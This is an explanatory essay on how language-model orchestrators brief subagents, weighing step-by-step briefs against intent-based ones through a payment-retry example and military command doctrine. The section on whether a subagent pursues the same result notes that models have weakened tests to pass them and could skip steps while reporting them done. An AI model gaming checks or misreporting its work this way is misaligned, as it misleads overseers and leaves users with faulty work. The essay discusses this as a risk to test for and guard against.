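# Purposes or procedures: how language-model orchestrators should specify tasks for subagents

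## What an orchestrator tells a subagent

A language model is a program that reads and writes text, and with tools such as web search or a command line it can carry out work. An orchestrator is a language model that divides a job, assigns the parts to other language models, called subagents, and combines their results. It defines each subagent's task in a brief, written in ordinary text. Passing a task to a subagent with its brief is called a handoff. Developers use this arrangement for web research, programming and personal assistants.

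An orchestrator can prescribe the steps of a task in its brief, or it can state the purpose of the work, the result to produce and what the subagent must not do, and leave the method open. Managers and officers face the same choice with people. An army's "commander's intent", for example, is a written statement of purpose for use when the plan no longer fits. Unlike a junior colleague, though, a subagent usually starts with no record of the conversation that led to its task.

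### How an orchestrated system runs

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for the release years of five books, including *The Hobbit* and *The Book Thief*. A single model could search for each title in turn, or an orchestrator can give each title to its own subagent and assemble the five answers. In the systems that Stojanovska and colleagues built, every subagent started fresh, received a subtask in the orchestrator's wording, searched the web and returned a final answer. The orchestrator did not receive the search results or the pages the subagent had opened.

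The reason for this separation is the context window, the text a model can see while it works: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the output of every search or command. Models reason less well as that text grows and fills with irrelevant material. *Subagents*, an OpenAI guide to its coding assistant Codex, calls this effect "context rot". Giving each subagent its own window keeps the irrelevant material out of the orchestrator's.

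Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) describe the mechanism formally in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*. A subagent's context starts with the orchestrator's input *x* and any standing instructions. Each turn adds a response, a tool call and the tool's output, until some last turn *T*. The orchestrator receives only the response from turn *T*. Using subagents usually shortens the longest single context window but increases the total amount of text, because the orchestrator has to repeat whatever the subagent needs.

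Commercial tools follow the same pattern, with exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for building agents on its Claude models, a parent agent passes a subagent only one string of text. The subagent also loads its own standing instructions, a file of project conventions and a list of tools. It does not get the parent's conversation, tool results or standing instructions unless it is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation. In the system that OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes, the main agent can also message or interrupt a subagent at work, and all the agents share a file system if the developer has supplied one. Later messages can therefore correct a brief, but a subagent that isn't a fork still starts from the brief. It won't see a remark the user made ten messages earlier unless the orchestrator repeats it or someone has put it in a file that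 the subagent reads.

### The parts of a brief

Suppose the owner of a web shop asks an orchestrator to make the shop safely retry card payments that fail at checkout, without charging anyone twice. The orchestrator might give one subagent the code that charges cards, a second the messages that customers see while they wait, and a third the tests. Unlike the five books, these parts depend on one another. For example, the message "please wait a moment" is wrong if the retries go on for hours.

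A brief for the first of these subagents can contain up to seven kinds of content.

| Part | What it settles | In the payment job |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Purpose | Why the work is worth doing | The shop loses orders when a payment fails for a passing reason |
| Desired result | The state of things when the work is done | An interrupted payment ends in one charge, or in a case that staff can resolve |
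| Constraints | What the subagent must not do, or must get approval for, whatever method it picks | Never charge a customer twice for one order |
| Method | The steps and their order | Send the charge, wait two seconds, send it again |
| Background | Facts the subagent cannot see for itself | The shop takes payments through Stripe |
| Output format | The form of the report | A list of changed files and the test results |
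| Stopping conditions | When to finish, give up or ask | Stop if the code already retries payments |

Few briefs contain all seven, and published checklists differ on which ones matter. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) asks for the exact question, the permitted sources, the permitted tools and actions, the return format, the success criteria, and when to stop and report uncertainty. *RobotUse* (2026), which applies the arrangement to robots, defines a handoff as a subgoal, its constraints and the relevant context. Its subagent returns when it has reached the subgoal, or when progress requires the main agent to reconsider the subgoal or the constraints. Neither list includes the purpose behind the task or the steps for doing it, so an orchestrator that followed either one would still have to choose between the two styles.

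### A delegation schema in practice

*AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes both the form that its orchestrator fills in to delegate a task and some of the briefs the orchestrator wrote. The orchestrator can only delegate or finish, so it never searches, runs code or edits files. The form has four fields: an instruction and the context, both free text; a list of tools the subagent may use; and the model that will do the work, chosen from a fixed list. Only the instruction and the model are compulsory.

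The software enforces the tools field as a constraint, since a subagent cannot call a tool it does not have. Purpose, result, steps, stopping conditions and all other constraints have no fields of their own, so the orchestrator either writes them in the free text or leaves them out. The software partly makes up for this on research questions and command-line jobs by pasting the user's original request under each subagent's task, "for reference". The template for repairing software repositories does not include the request.

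The context field seems to matter, whether or not it is compulsory. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research problems, the system scored 86% when subagents received only the instruction, 84% when they inherited the orchestrator's entire history, and 96% when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. The gaps are only five or six questions, so their exact sizes deserve little weight, but they fit the account of context windows above, in which subagents do worse with too little background or with all of it.

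One GAIA question is how many of the twelve zodiac animals in a 2015 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art have a visible hand. The orchestrator's first brief was a numbered list of five steps. The third step directed the subagent to the museum's online collection and suggested a range of catalogue numbers, which the orchestrator had supplied from memory and which belonged to unrelated works. In the second brief, the orchestrator corrected the steps and added a warning in the context field not to use the old numbers. The system reached the right answer, eleven, on its tenth turn. An orchestrator often writes steps before anyone has looked at the material, so the subagent may receive a wrong guess as an instruction.

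No software could have caught that error, because the field accepts any text. In *SemaClaw*, a framework for personal assistants, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write that the interface between orchestrator and subagent "is fundamentally a prompt". They contrast it with a typed contract, in which a program declares what fields it expects and in what form. Prose is flexible and people can read it, but it leaves the orchestrator solely responsible for specifying the task correctly.

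*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build AI agents, includes one failure that produced an error and one that didn't, though neither involved a handoff to a subagent. In the first, a model built a banking agent that expected a field named "message", but the benchmark sent one named "messages". The server immediately rejected the request and named the missing field. In the second, another model's banking agent transferred a customer to a human but wrote a free-text summary where the bank's system required a reason from a set list. The transfer went through, the system recorded the reason as "other", and the agent failed the task without an error. A badly worded brief is also likely to fail without producing an error.

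Some designers want to replace part of the brief's prose. In *Agent Contracts* (2026), the orchestrator issues each worker a structured subcontract with seven components, and cannot grant more than its own contract allows. Such a contract suits anything a program can count, such as a budget. A rule like "Do not charge anyone twice" is harder to reduce to a number, and in most systems it remains a sentence in the brief.

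### Two styles and the range between them

An intent-based specification is a brief that states the purpose, desired result and constraints, and leaves the method to the subagent. A detailed specification prescribes the steps and their order. These are the two ends of a spectrum of latitude, which is the range of methods and decisions that a brief leaves to the subagent.

Length is a poor guide to where a brief falls on that range, because a brief can be detailed about the result or about the method. The orchestrator could write three pages on the payment job, defining every possible order status, the wording of every message and the longest acceptable delay, without prescribing any steps. An instruction as short as "Retry three times" specifies only method. Piriyakulkij and colleagues separate the result from the method in their reusable task packages. The description of a package states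 in plain language what the subagent needs as input and what it must return, and the procedure sits in a separate file. The main agent can therefore hold the subagent to an exact output without seeing the procedure.

Constraints and method are also easy to confuse. "Never charge a customer twice" is a constraint because it holds under any method. "Send the same key with every retry" is a step in one method of meeting that constraint. If the payment company offered no keys, that step would be useless, but the subagent could still avoid a second charge by looking up the first one before trying again.

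### One job, three briefs

The payment job is difficult because a payment can succeed even when the connection fails. *Advanced error handling*, from the payment company Stripe's documentation, warns that the connection may close before the answer arrives, and that reconnecting does not reveal whether the original request succeeded. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the shop attaches to a charge. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that if the shop repeats the request with the same key, the customer pays only once.

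The remedy is limited because Stripe may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and a key reused after deletion creates a new request, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. Reusing a live key with different details produces an error. Stripe therefore advises retrying with the same key and details for up to 24 hours, then stopping and finding out what happened to the original charge.

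Here is the brief as steps:

> 1. Find the function that sends charges to Stripe.
> 2. Before the first attempt, create a random idempotency key and save it with the order.
> 3. Send the charge with that key.
> 4. If the connection times out, wait two seconds and send the same charge with the same key. Retry at most three times, doubling the wait each time.
> 5. If the last retry times out, mark the order "payment failed" and return the customer to the checkout page.
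> 6. Run the existing tests and list the lines you changed.

This brief leaves the subagent little to decide beyond the wording of the code, and a reviewer can check the work line by line. The first four steps are sound, but the fifth is flawed because the shop still doesn't know after the last timeout whether Stripe took the money. A customer who returns to checkout and pays again does so under a new key, and so could be charged twice. A subagent that follows every step has built the fault the owner asked it to prevent. A capable model might spot the problem anyway, but the orchestrator never mentions double charging or tells the subagent what to do if a step looks wrong. The brief also doesn't cover a card that the bank refuses outright, or a Stripe library that already retries by itself.

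Here is the same job as intent with constraints:

> This task is meant to stop the shop losing orders when a payment fails for a temporary reason. When it is done, such a payment should go through without any action from the customer, or the order should end in a state that staff can resolve. Never charge a customer twice for one order, even when you don't know whether an earlier attempt succeeded. Do not test on live cards, and get approval before changing the orders database. Choose the method yourself, then report what you changed and how it meets these constraints.

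Now the subagent has grounds to reject the bad fifth step. It must still decide which failures count as temporary, how often and for how long to retry, and whether to rely on keys or look up the earlier charge first. The constraint alone won't prevent mistakes caused by gaps in the subagent's knowledge. For example, it could schedule one retry each morning for three days under the same key, which looks safe but isn't, because Stripe may have deleted the key by the second morning. The subagent that writes the customer messages also can't tell from its own brief whether retrying takes ten seconds or a day.

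A mixture keeps the purpose, result and constraints of the second brief word for word, and replaces its last paragraph:

> These points are fixed. Save one idempotency key for each payment before the first attempt, and resend it with unchanged details. Don't retry more than 24 hours after the first attempt. While the outcome is unknown, show the order as "payment pending" and don't accept a second payment for it. After 24 hours, pass the order to staff. Decide everything else yourself, but stop and report if the code or the Stripe library already retries, or if a fixed point conflicts with a constraint. Report the files you changed, the failures you treat as temporary, and the test results.

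The orchestrator has prescribed the method where a plausible mistake would cost a customer money and where another subagent's work depends on the answer. That subagent's messages can now refer to "payment pending" and allow for a day's wait. The subagent receiving this brief still decides the intervals, the number of retries, how to sort failures and how to structure the code. This brief is the longest of the three, and it works only if the orchestrator already knew about the 24-hour limit. It also has a commercial drawback, since a customer whose payment really did fail may have to wait a day to try again. The owner might not accept that, and the subagent has no authority to change it.

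Which brief is best depends on what one wants from it. Five tests bear on the choice:

- Performance: how often the finished work is correct, and at what cost in time and computation.
- Coherence: whether the subagents' combined actions serve one goal without undoing or contradicting each other.
- Fidelity to the goal: whether the work still serves what the user asked for, constraints included.
- Predictability: how well the issuer of a brief can foretell what the subagent will do, and how little repeated runs differ.
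- Auditability: how readily someone can establish afterwards which agent did what, on what authority, and whether it was right.

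## The argument from friction

Nineteenth-century Prussian officers developed the best-known argument for stating a purpose and leaving the method open. Their armies were too large and spread out for any general to watch, and their argument starts with the reasons simple orders go wrong.

### Friction and the limits of plans

In *On War*, the Prussian general Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the many small difficulties that make action in war depart from plans. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His example is a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day's journey by evening but meets several troubles, none of which would have mattered much alone. The next station has no fresh horses, or only bad ones. Then the country turns hilly, the roads are poor, the night is dark, and the traveller is glad to reach even the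 following station and its miserable lodging.

Small risks add up over the course of a plan. If a plan has ten steps, and each has an independent 95% chance of meeting the conditions it assumes, the whole plan runs as written only about 60% of the time.

Clausewitz found friction inside the army as well as around it. A battalion consists of individuals, and the least important of them can delay it. Fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A commander can't plan for all of this, because friction can arise anywhere and depends largely on chance.

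In his chapter on friction, Clausewitz relies on the general's experience, judgement and strength of will, though he warns that an iron will crushes the army along with the obstacles. He does not conclude that commanders should delegate, nor does that follow from friction alone. The argument for delegation came later, from Moltke, the chief of the Prussian general staff. In *On Strategy* (1871), he argued that the first battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see past it, so no plan is certain beyond first contact with the enemy's main force.

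The popular version of Moltke's remark, "No plan survives contact with the enemy", leaves out his qualifications. According to the U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command, he thought a staff could calculate the mobilization and first concentration of its forces. He objected to detailed plans for events nobody could foresee.

### From Auftragstaktik to commander's intent

Moltke promoted a style of command known as Auftragstaktik, literally "mission tactics". The commander gives a subordinate a goal, the resources to reach it and a time limit, and the subordinate decides how. A detailed order would also set the route, the formation and the timing of each move. Under Auftragstaktik, officers had to adapt to what they saw in front of them, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions. Moltke thought that a commander who constantly intervened and took over his subordinates' work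 made them less effective and left himself with more than he could do. The German army wrote the approach into its drill regulations in 1888.

Tactical Notebook's *Commander's Intent* contains a German example of such an order: "The advance guard will delay the enemy." The guard's commander can choose any method. He also knows to hold the enemy's attention without launching a full-scale attack, although the order doesn't mention that limit. A reader who didn't share the German army's understanding of "delay" could easily miss the limit.

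The U.S. Army's 1905 field regulations already advised against detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when its author could not fully foresee the circumstances. The Army's *Operations* (1982), the field manual known as FM 100-5, required "mission orders" at every level of command. Such an order needed to cover only what the commander wanted done and why, the limits needed for coordination, and the resources available. A subordinate whose orders no longer fitted the situation had to inform the commander and propose an alternative. If that was impossible, the subordinate had to act as the commander would have and report as soon as possible.

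According to *Commander's Intent* (Straight, 1996), the 1993 edition called for a concise statement of purpose and desired end state that soldiers two levels down could understand. The 2019 manual similarly defines commander's intent as a clear and concise expression of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which should help subordinates achieve the commander's results without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. The U.S. Army adds that an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long.

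### The argument in six premises

The argument that runs from friction to mission orders needs six premises:

1. Circumstances will depart from the plan.
2. The subordinate will see this before the superior does.
3. Asking the superior what to do will be slow or impossible.
4. The subordinate knows the purpose of the task.
5. The subordinate is competent and shares a doctrine with the superior.
6. The subordinate wants the same result as the superior.

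If all six hold, the superior should state the purpose, the desired result and the limits, and leave the method to the subordinate.

The first three premises establish that the person on the spot has to decide, and the other three that this person will decide well. The Prussian army could spend years developing competence, doctrine and loyalty before a battle. But an orchestrator briefs a new subagent in one message, and can rely only on the model's training and a few standing files.

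### Surprises, and who sees them first

Subagents, like soldiers, run into circumstances their plan didn't anticipate. A file may be missing, a website may block automated visitors, or an assumption in the brief may be false, as with the catalogue numbers in Ruan and colleagues' museum question. In the payment job, the Stripe library might already retry failed charges, so a subagent that added its own retries would multiply the number of attempts.

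The causes are different, though. Clausewitz thought that danger and physical exertion might be the greatest sources of friction, and a subagent faces neither. The nearest thing to exhaustion is the decline in a model's reasoning as its context fills. More importantly, an enemy reacts to a general's plan, while most code and documents stay the same until somebody edits them. The orchestrator's catalogue numbers, for example, were wrong before the subagent started work. An orchestrator can therefore often remove the uncertainty by having one subagent inspect the material first. It can then write detailed steps from that subagent's report. This works less well on live websites, or when several subagents are editing the same files.

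An orchestrator can also write contingencies into a detailed brief, as armies do with the alternative plans they call branches. A few of these are useful, but the number needed can grow quickly. If the right response to one surprise depends on which others occur, a brief that allows for five possible surprises has to cover 32 combinations.

The second premise, that the subordinate sees the surprise first, holds more firmly for subagents than for officers. A general can ride forward and look, but an orchestrator that can only delegate, such as the one Ruan and colleagues describe, learns about the material only through its subagents.

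Still, a subagent can see a fact without being able to tell that it matters. The one that writes the retry code may not know that a day of retries would make another subagent's message to customers wrong. The U.S. Army expects officers to weigh the benefit of acting on their own against the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. A subagent usually can't do this, because it knows almost nothing about the job beyond its own part.

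### Whether the subagent can ask

The argument assumes that asking for clarification is slow or impossible. That was plainly true of Moltke's armies, and it may be true of future ones. Angus Fletcher and Tom Gaines, writing for the Modern War Institute, expect a capable enemy to jam radios and attack satellites, and recommend commander's intent as a way for units to coordinate during the blackout. Subagents normally face no such enemy, and could ask the orchestrator a question and get an answer in seconds.

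Many systems, including Stojanovska and colleagues', nevertheless make the premise true by design, because they let a subagent send back only a final answer. When the brief no longer fits the task, a subagent in such a system can either improvise or end the task early and put its question in the final report. Ending early is safer, but the orchestrator then usually has to start a fresh subagent, which must read the same material again. OpenAI's system makes corrections easier by letting the main agent message a subagent while it works, but somebody still has to notice that a correction is needed.

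Military doctrine supports having a subagent ask when it can. The 1982 manual allowed an officer to act alone only if it was impossible to inform the commander first. Under the 2019 manual, subordinates should also contact the commander if time permits, but an officer unsure whether to ask or to seize a fleeting opportunity should act, provided the action stays within the commander's intent. That preference for action makes sense against an enemy who exploits delay, but it has little bearing on the payment job, where waiting a minute does almost no harm and an unapproved change to the orders database could do a great deal.

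Questions burden the orchestrator even when messages travel quickly. The U.S. Army says it delegates partly because no single person can keep up with the number of decisions in combat, and an orchestrator has a similar problem. If 20 subagents send five questions each, they add 100 exchanges to the context window they were supposed to keep clear. The orchestrator may not have the answers either, in which case the job waits for the user, who could be asleep. A sensible developer would provide a channel for questions and have subagents use it for decisions that are hard to reverse or that affect another subagent's work. Subagents would make the other decisions themselves, because Moltke's warning about commanders who do everyone's job still applies.

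### Purpose and shared doctrine

The premise that the subordinate knows the purpose is false for most subagents unless the orchestrator explains it. An officer can learn the purpose from the written intent, from earlier conversations and from months of working with the commander. The U.S. Army wants commanders to deliver their intent in person when possible, so that subordinates can clear up specific points. A new subagent has little beyond its brief. If the brief is "add retries to the payment code", the subagent can guess that the shop wants to lose fewer orders, but it can't tell that the owner would rather lose an order than charge somebody twice.

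This premise is the easiest to repair, since a sentence or two stating the purpose may be enough. Ruan and colleagues' software pasted the user's original request under some subtasks, which resembles the army's practice of telling soldiers what the commander two levels up wants. Forking the whole conversation also supplies the purpose, but it includes all the irrelevant material.

An orchestrator that copied the army's brevity would probably write too little. According to Marine Corps University's *The Cmdr's Intent*, the length of an intent statement depends mainly on how long the commander has worked with the subordinates and on their combined operational experience. A fresh subagent has never worked with the orchestrator. "The advance guard will delay the enemy" was a complete order because its reader already knew a great deal. An equivalent brief for a subagent would also have to state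 the ban on a full-scale attack.

The armies also had ways to check that a subordinate had understood. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William T. Sherman, ordering him to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see a plan. Sherman sent one within a week, and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or another Union general. Sherman could connect his task to theirs because Grant had explained how all the armies would work together. An orchestrator could likewise ask for a plan before work begins, if the system lets a subagent report and then continue. This check is worth having because, in a later US simulation, company commanders who had their superior's written intent often chose differently from what that superior expected.

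Competence and shared doctrine partly carry over to subagents. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller et al., 2024) attributes Moltke's success to officers so carefully selected and so interchangeable that they could predict one another without communicating. Copies of one language model are more interchangeable than any officers, since they have the same general knowledge and much the same coding habits. A developer can also test the model on thousands of tasks before giving it latitude, and the results apply to every copy, whereas an army must assess each officer separately.

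But copies share their training and nothing since. Suppose two of them each need a name for an order whose payment is in doubt. One picks "payment pending" and the other "awaiting confirmation". Both names are sensible, but the shop's software fails because they don't match. An army's doctrine settles many such conventions before the battle. A file of project conventions, like the one Anthropic's subagents load at the start, can do the same for a program, as long as somebody thought to include the relevant convention.

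Copies with the same training are also likely to share gaps in knowledge. If one lacks knowledge of Stripe's 24-hour limit, a second copy that reviews its work probably lacks it too. The premise is weaker still when the orchestrator and subagent are different models, as they can be in Ruan and colleagues' system, because the subagent could be less capable than the orchestrator or interpret the same words differently.

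### Whether the subagent pursues the same result

A superior who gives mission orders also assumes that the subordinate wants what the superior wants. Armies take steps to justify this assumption. According to the U.S. Army, commanders and soldiers build trust through shared experience, based on competence, character and commitment. The Army also holds subordinates accountable for how they use the authority they receive, and an officer who abuses it can lose their career.

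A subagent can be said to "want" a result simply if its behaviour tends to produce that result. Developers often train models on automatically scored tasks, and a model may learn to produce whatever earns the score instead of what the user needs. Such a subagent, asked for retry code that passes the tests, might weaken the tests, as models have done in some experiments. It could do this even if it understood the purpose perfectly, so stating the purpose better would not necessarily help.

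Latitude makes this failure worse, because a subagent that is free to choose its method can choose one that serves some other goal. Detailed steps offer only partial protection. The subagent can skip a step and report having done it, though a reviewer with a list of steps at least knows what to look for. The threat of punishment doesn't help, since a subagent typically has no career to lose and often stops running after its final report.

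An orchestrator therefore can't assume that a subagent shares its aim, and can't create a shared aim by writing a better brief. The developer has to test for one beforehand, on tasks like those the subagent will receive. Software can also enforce some constraints regardless of what the subagent pursues. For example, a subagent can't charge a live payment card if the software gives it no access to one.

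### What the argument supports

An intent-based brief states the purpose of a task and leaves out the steps, but friction is a much better reason for stating the purpose than for leaving out the steps. A subagent that meets a missing file or a faulty instruction needs the purpose to judge whether to improvise, ask or stop. Leaving out the steps helps mainly when the orchestrator doesn't know good ones, and it can often learn them by having the material inspected first. If the subagent can ask questions, a list of steps could still work despite many surprises, provided it came with a statement of purpose and an instruction to report any step that didn't fit.

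Armed forces also vary how much detail they specify. In an air assault, the U.S. Army plans the flight and landing in detail because many units must act together, but leaves the fighting on the ground much more open. According to Straight, the Marine Corps prescribes method only as far as coordination requires. The U.S. Air Force centralizes more than either because its aircraft can strike anywhere in a theatre of war and someone has to divide the targets among them. Its central staff picks most of the targets but still leaves the technique to the crews. Delegating further can be risky, as in Moshe Dayan's 1956 Sinai campaign, where Israeli brigade commanders had great independence and failed to coordinate.

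The U.S. Army's list of considerations for setting the level of control also includes risk, training, trust and shared understanding. A new subagent that has no record of the conversation and hasn't been tested for how reliably it pursues the goal would score badly on the last two. By the army's criteria, it should start under fairly tight control in any task where a mistake is hard to undo, such as changing how a shop charges cards. It could have more freedom when searching a museum's website, where a wrong turn wastes only some time and computation.

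A brief that contains both purpose and steps also needs a rule for when they conflict. Clemens Spohn, in a German article of 1907 that Tactical Notebook has republished in English, describes a major with orders to occupy a hill and to protect his regiment. He can't do both, because staying on the hill would leave the regiment exposed and moving to defend it would disobey the order to hold the hill. A subagent would be in the same position if its brief combined the flawed fifth step of the payment job with the ban on double charges. Fletcher and Gaines advise commanders to rank their priorities strictly, which would let the subagent drop the step and carry on. The mixed payment brief instead requires it to stop and report. Stopping is better when somebody can answer soon, and ranking is better when nobody can and delay would do harm.

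## How well officers grasp a superior's intent

A statement of purpose can guide a subordinate only if the subordinate uses it and understands it as the superior meant it. In an exercise with four U.S. Army battalions, company commanders often did neither, and only about half of their decisions satisfied the superior who had written the statement.

### An exercise in which the plan stopped working

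In the exercise that *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) describes, four battalion commanders received an order from their brigade to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. They and their staffs had a week to write battalion orders, including an intent statement, for the four company commanders in each battalion. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to their battalion commander. They thought the whole exercise was practice in writing orders.

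An investigator read the orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the company could not complete its mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the second, the company had completed its mission more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods thought the intent statements contained enough information to guide a response to either report.

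The battalion commanders first described the responses they expected. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what they would do, and the battalion commanders watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched their intent.

Sixteen company commanders gave 32 responses, two each. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of them, or 53%, but Shattuck and Woods discounted six of those. In three cases, the company commander had misread the situation and so stayed in place, which happened to be what the superior wanted. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the superior's, but the superior had accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". That left 11 matches, or 34% of the responses.

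Discounting the accidental matches makes sense because they don't show any understanding. The case for discounting the other three is weaker, since a superior who accepts a different decision may recognize that it serves the same purpose. Discounting only the accidental matches gives a figure of 14 of 32, or 44%.

### How the successful officers differed

Company commanders who matched their superior's intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the intent statement, so many of the failures may have come from neglecting the intent rather than misunderstanding it. Similarly, a purpose stated at the start of a subagent's task could have little influence on a decision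 it makes fifty steps later, even though the brief stays in its context window.

The unsuccessful officers made other mistakes. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an unexpected event nearby threatened the battalion's larger goal. One decided to move his company when there was too little time, so the enemy would have attacked its flank on the way. Others overlooked information about enemy units, and a few refused to act until they knew more.

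In some cases, the two officers disagreed about what a doctrinal term meant. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a research review for the U.S. Army, gives the example of "delay", the word on which the German order to the advance guard depended. Officers can evidently attend the same schools and still interpret a one-word task differently.

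The company commanders had served under their superior for anywhere from a week to 21 months, but length of service showed no correlation with success. Though a weak correlation could easily be missed in a sample of 16 officers, the result is a reason to doubt that people come to understand a superior's intent just by working together.

None of these patterns establishes a cause. The officers who consulted the intent statement may have been more competent in general. If so, reminding the others to read it would help less than the comparison suggests.

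### What officers write in an intent statement

The statements themselves may have been part of the problem. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which Holder reports ranged from 21 to 484 words. Most were between 76 and 200 words, and they often lacked the content and structure that doctrine required.

Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command*, summarizes Klein's closer analysis of 35 statements from U.S. Army field exercises. All but one described the desired outcome, but only eight gave the higher-level goals behind the mission. More than a third of the content concerned the plan, which officers had already set out elsewhere in the order. Stewart's chapter in *Command Intent*, edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), reports that only five statements named an outcome to avoid. Klein thought the exercises might explain the missing goals, because no division or corps was taking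 part and the brigades therefore had no real higher-level operation to refer to.

One brigade commander's statement of intent at the Army's National Training Center in California, for example, began with a purpose, to protect the corps' rear area and the build-up of reinforcements, and ended with the positions the brigade should hold. Most of the text in between described methods. One unit was to secure a particular hill, another was to envelop an enemy force, and artillery was to wear the enemy down along the way. Read literally, the statement meant that a subordinate who couldn't carry out the assigned task would have failed to meet the commander's intent.

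Before a later operation, a battalion commander asked the same brigade commander to clarify the battalion's mission. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, picked out one task and explained that another unit wouldn't get through unless the battalion did that task properly. This explanation was a better intent statement than the written one because it gave a reason that the battalion commander could still use if the plan failed.

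The statements in Shattuck and Woods's exercise had a similar weakness. Officers learned to include purpose, method and end state, and the method sections were often very specific. Shattuck and Woods compare such a statement to a single path through a problem. It helps as long as the path, or a planned alternative, stays open. When something unforeseen blocks the path, the subordinate needs to know which outcomes would still be acceptable. The exercise didn't test purely intent-based orders, because the company commanders had a full battalion plan and an intent statement that often contained steps of its own.

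### What a match measures

Stewart mainly criticizes the exercise for comparing each response with the one course of action the battalion commander had in mind, although an intent usually permits several. In the payment job, if the owner expected the subagent to resend the idempotency key, a subagent that looked up the earlier charge instead would fail this kind of test. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected may therefore have served their intent well.

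Stewart suspects that the test reflects a national habit. He suggests that American commanders tend to use intent to lead subordinates to a particular solution, while British commanders use it to set the boundaries within which subordinates can find their own. He does not consider the evidence conclusive.

The battalion commanders stated their expectations in advance, so the exercise measured how predictable the officers' decisions were more directly than how faithful they were to the goal. Predictability matters most when other people's work depends on the decision, as the customer messages depend on the retry schedule.

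The exercise also didn't show whose idea would have succeeded, because nobody played out the battles. A company commander who disagreed with a superior may have had the better one. The friction argument favours the person on the spot largely because that person sees things the superior can't, but the exercise removed this advantage by giving both officers the same situation reports.

The sample was small. Even if all 32 responses had been independent, the 53% acceptance rate would be compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 69%. The uncertainty is greater than that because each officer responded twice and the four officers in a battalion worked from the same intent statement.

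The exercise's main limitation for choosing between the two styles is that no group received detailed orders without an intent statement. Such a group might well have done worse, since the investigator chose situations that the plan didn't cover, and rigid adherence to procedure was one of the ways officers failed. The exercise is good evidence that writing down an intent does not ensure that subordinates will act on it, but it provides no evidence that detailed orders would have worked better.

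### Explicit and implicit intent

Even a well-written statement leaves most of what a superior wants unsaid. Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, of Canada's defence research agency, call what a superior says or writes "explicit intent". "Implicit intent" is everything the superior assumes the subordinate will understand without being told, based on personal experience, military training and a shared culture. They compare intent to an iceberg, with the explicit part above the water. In the payment job, the ban on double charges is explicit, but how long the owner would keep a customer waiting to avoid one is implicit until somebody writes it down.

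A chapter in Stouffer and Farley's book notes that nobody has shown that the layers of implicit intent differ in influence as the iceberg picture implies. But one experiment suggests that some parts of an intent are harder to grasp than others. More than 100 staff in a multinational headquarters, spread across several countries, judged whether statements about their commander's intent were true or false. The commander had helped to write the statements. This design avoids Stewart's objection because it tests whether people know what falls inside and outside the intent, without requiring them to choose the same solution as the commander.

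One analysis put officers' accuracy at 70%, which was better than guessing. The teams closest to the commander in the organization did best, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Stewart suggests that rejecting these takes more implicit knowledge, since orders contain little about what the commander doesn't want. Staff in countries where English wasn't the main language scored lower but were just as confident, so asking them whether they understood would not have revealed the problem.

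Subordinates can also agree with one another and still misjudge their superior's intent. In an Australian army experiment that Stewart describes, three subordinate commanders largely agreed on how to rank the possible reactions to a surprise, but their superior ranked the reactions differently.

Implicit intent normally develops slowly, through training and experience. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tried to speed this up with a training method that fits on a folding card. A leader describes a scenario, asks "what if" questions, and has the subordinates explain their answers and their reasoning. The leader then explains how those answers compare with what he or she would want.

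The researchers tested the method on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. The soldiers spent about 25 minutes learning it and then discussed one tactical and one social scenario for 45 to 75 minutes. Questionnaires before and after the discussion measured how closely the subordinates' answers matched their leader's. Both the match and the teams' cohesion improved significantly. 70% of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

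The study had no control group, so an hour of ordinary conversation might have brought the soldiers' answers just as close together. This is a serious possibility because the researchers had assembled some of the teams at random from strangers, with one member playing the company commander. The soldiers filled in the second questionnaire straight after the discussion, and nobody tested whether they later made better decisions. The result supports talking through surprises as a way to bring people's answers closer together, at least for an hour or two.

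### Stating the priorities

Another approach is to make more of the intent explicit. *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent* (Winner, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) compared two kinds of intent statement in a simulated law-enforcement task. One prescribed the specific actions the commander preferred, while the other gave the values for choosing among actions, such as how much weight to put on risk and cost. When the mission changed unexpectedly, subordinates' rankings of the possible courses of action agreed more closely with the commander's if the statement gave values.

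Shattuck and Woods's exercise had no such comparison. This one favours intent over prescribed actions when the plan fails, but it still measures agreement with the commander, and it compares two intent statements rather than two complete sets of orders.

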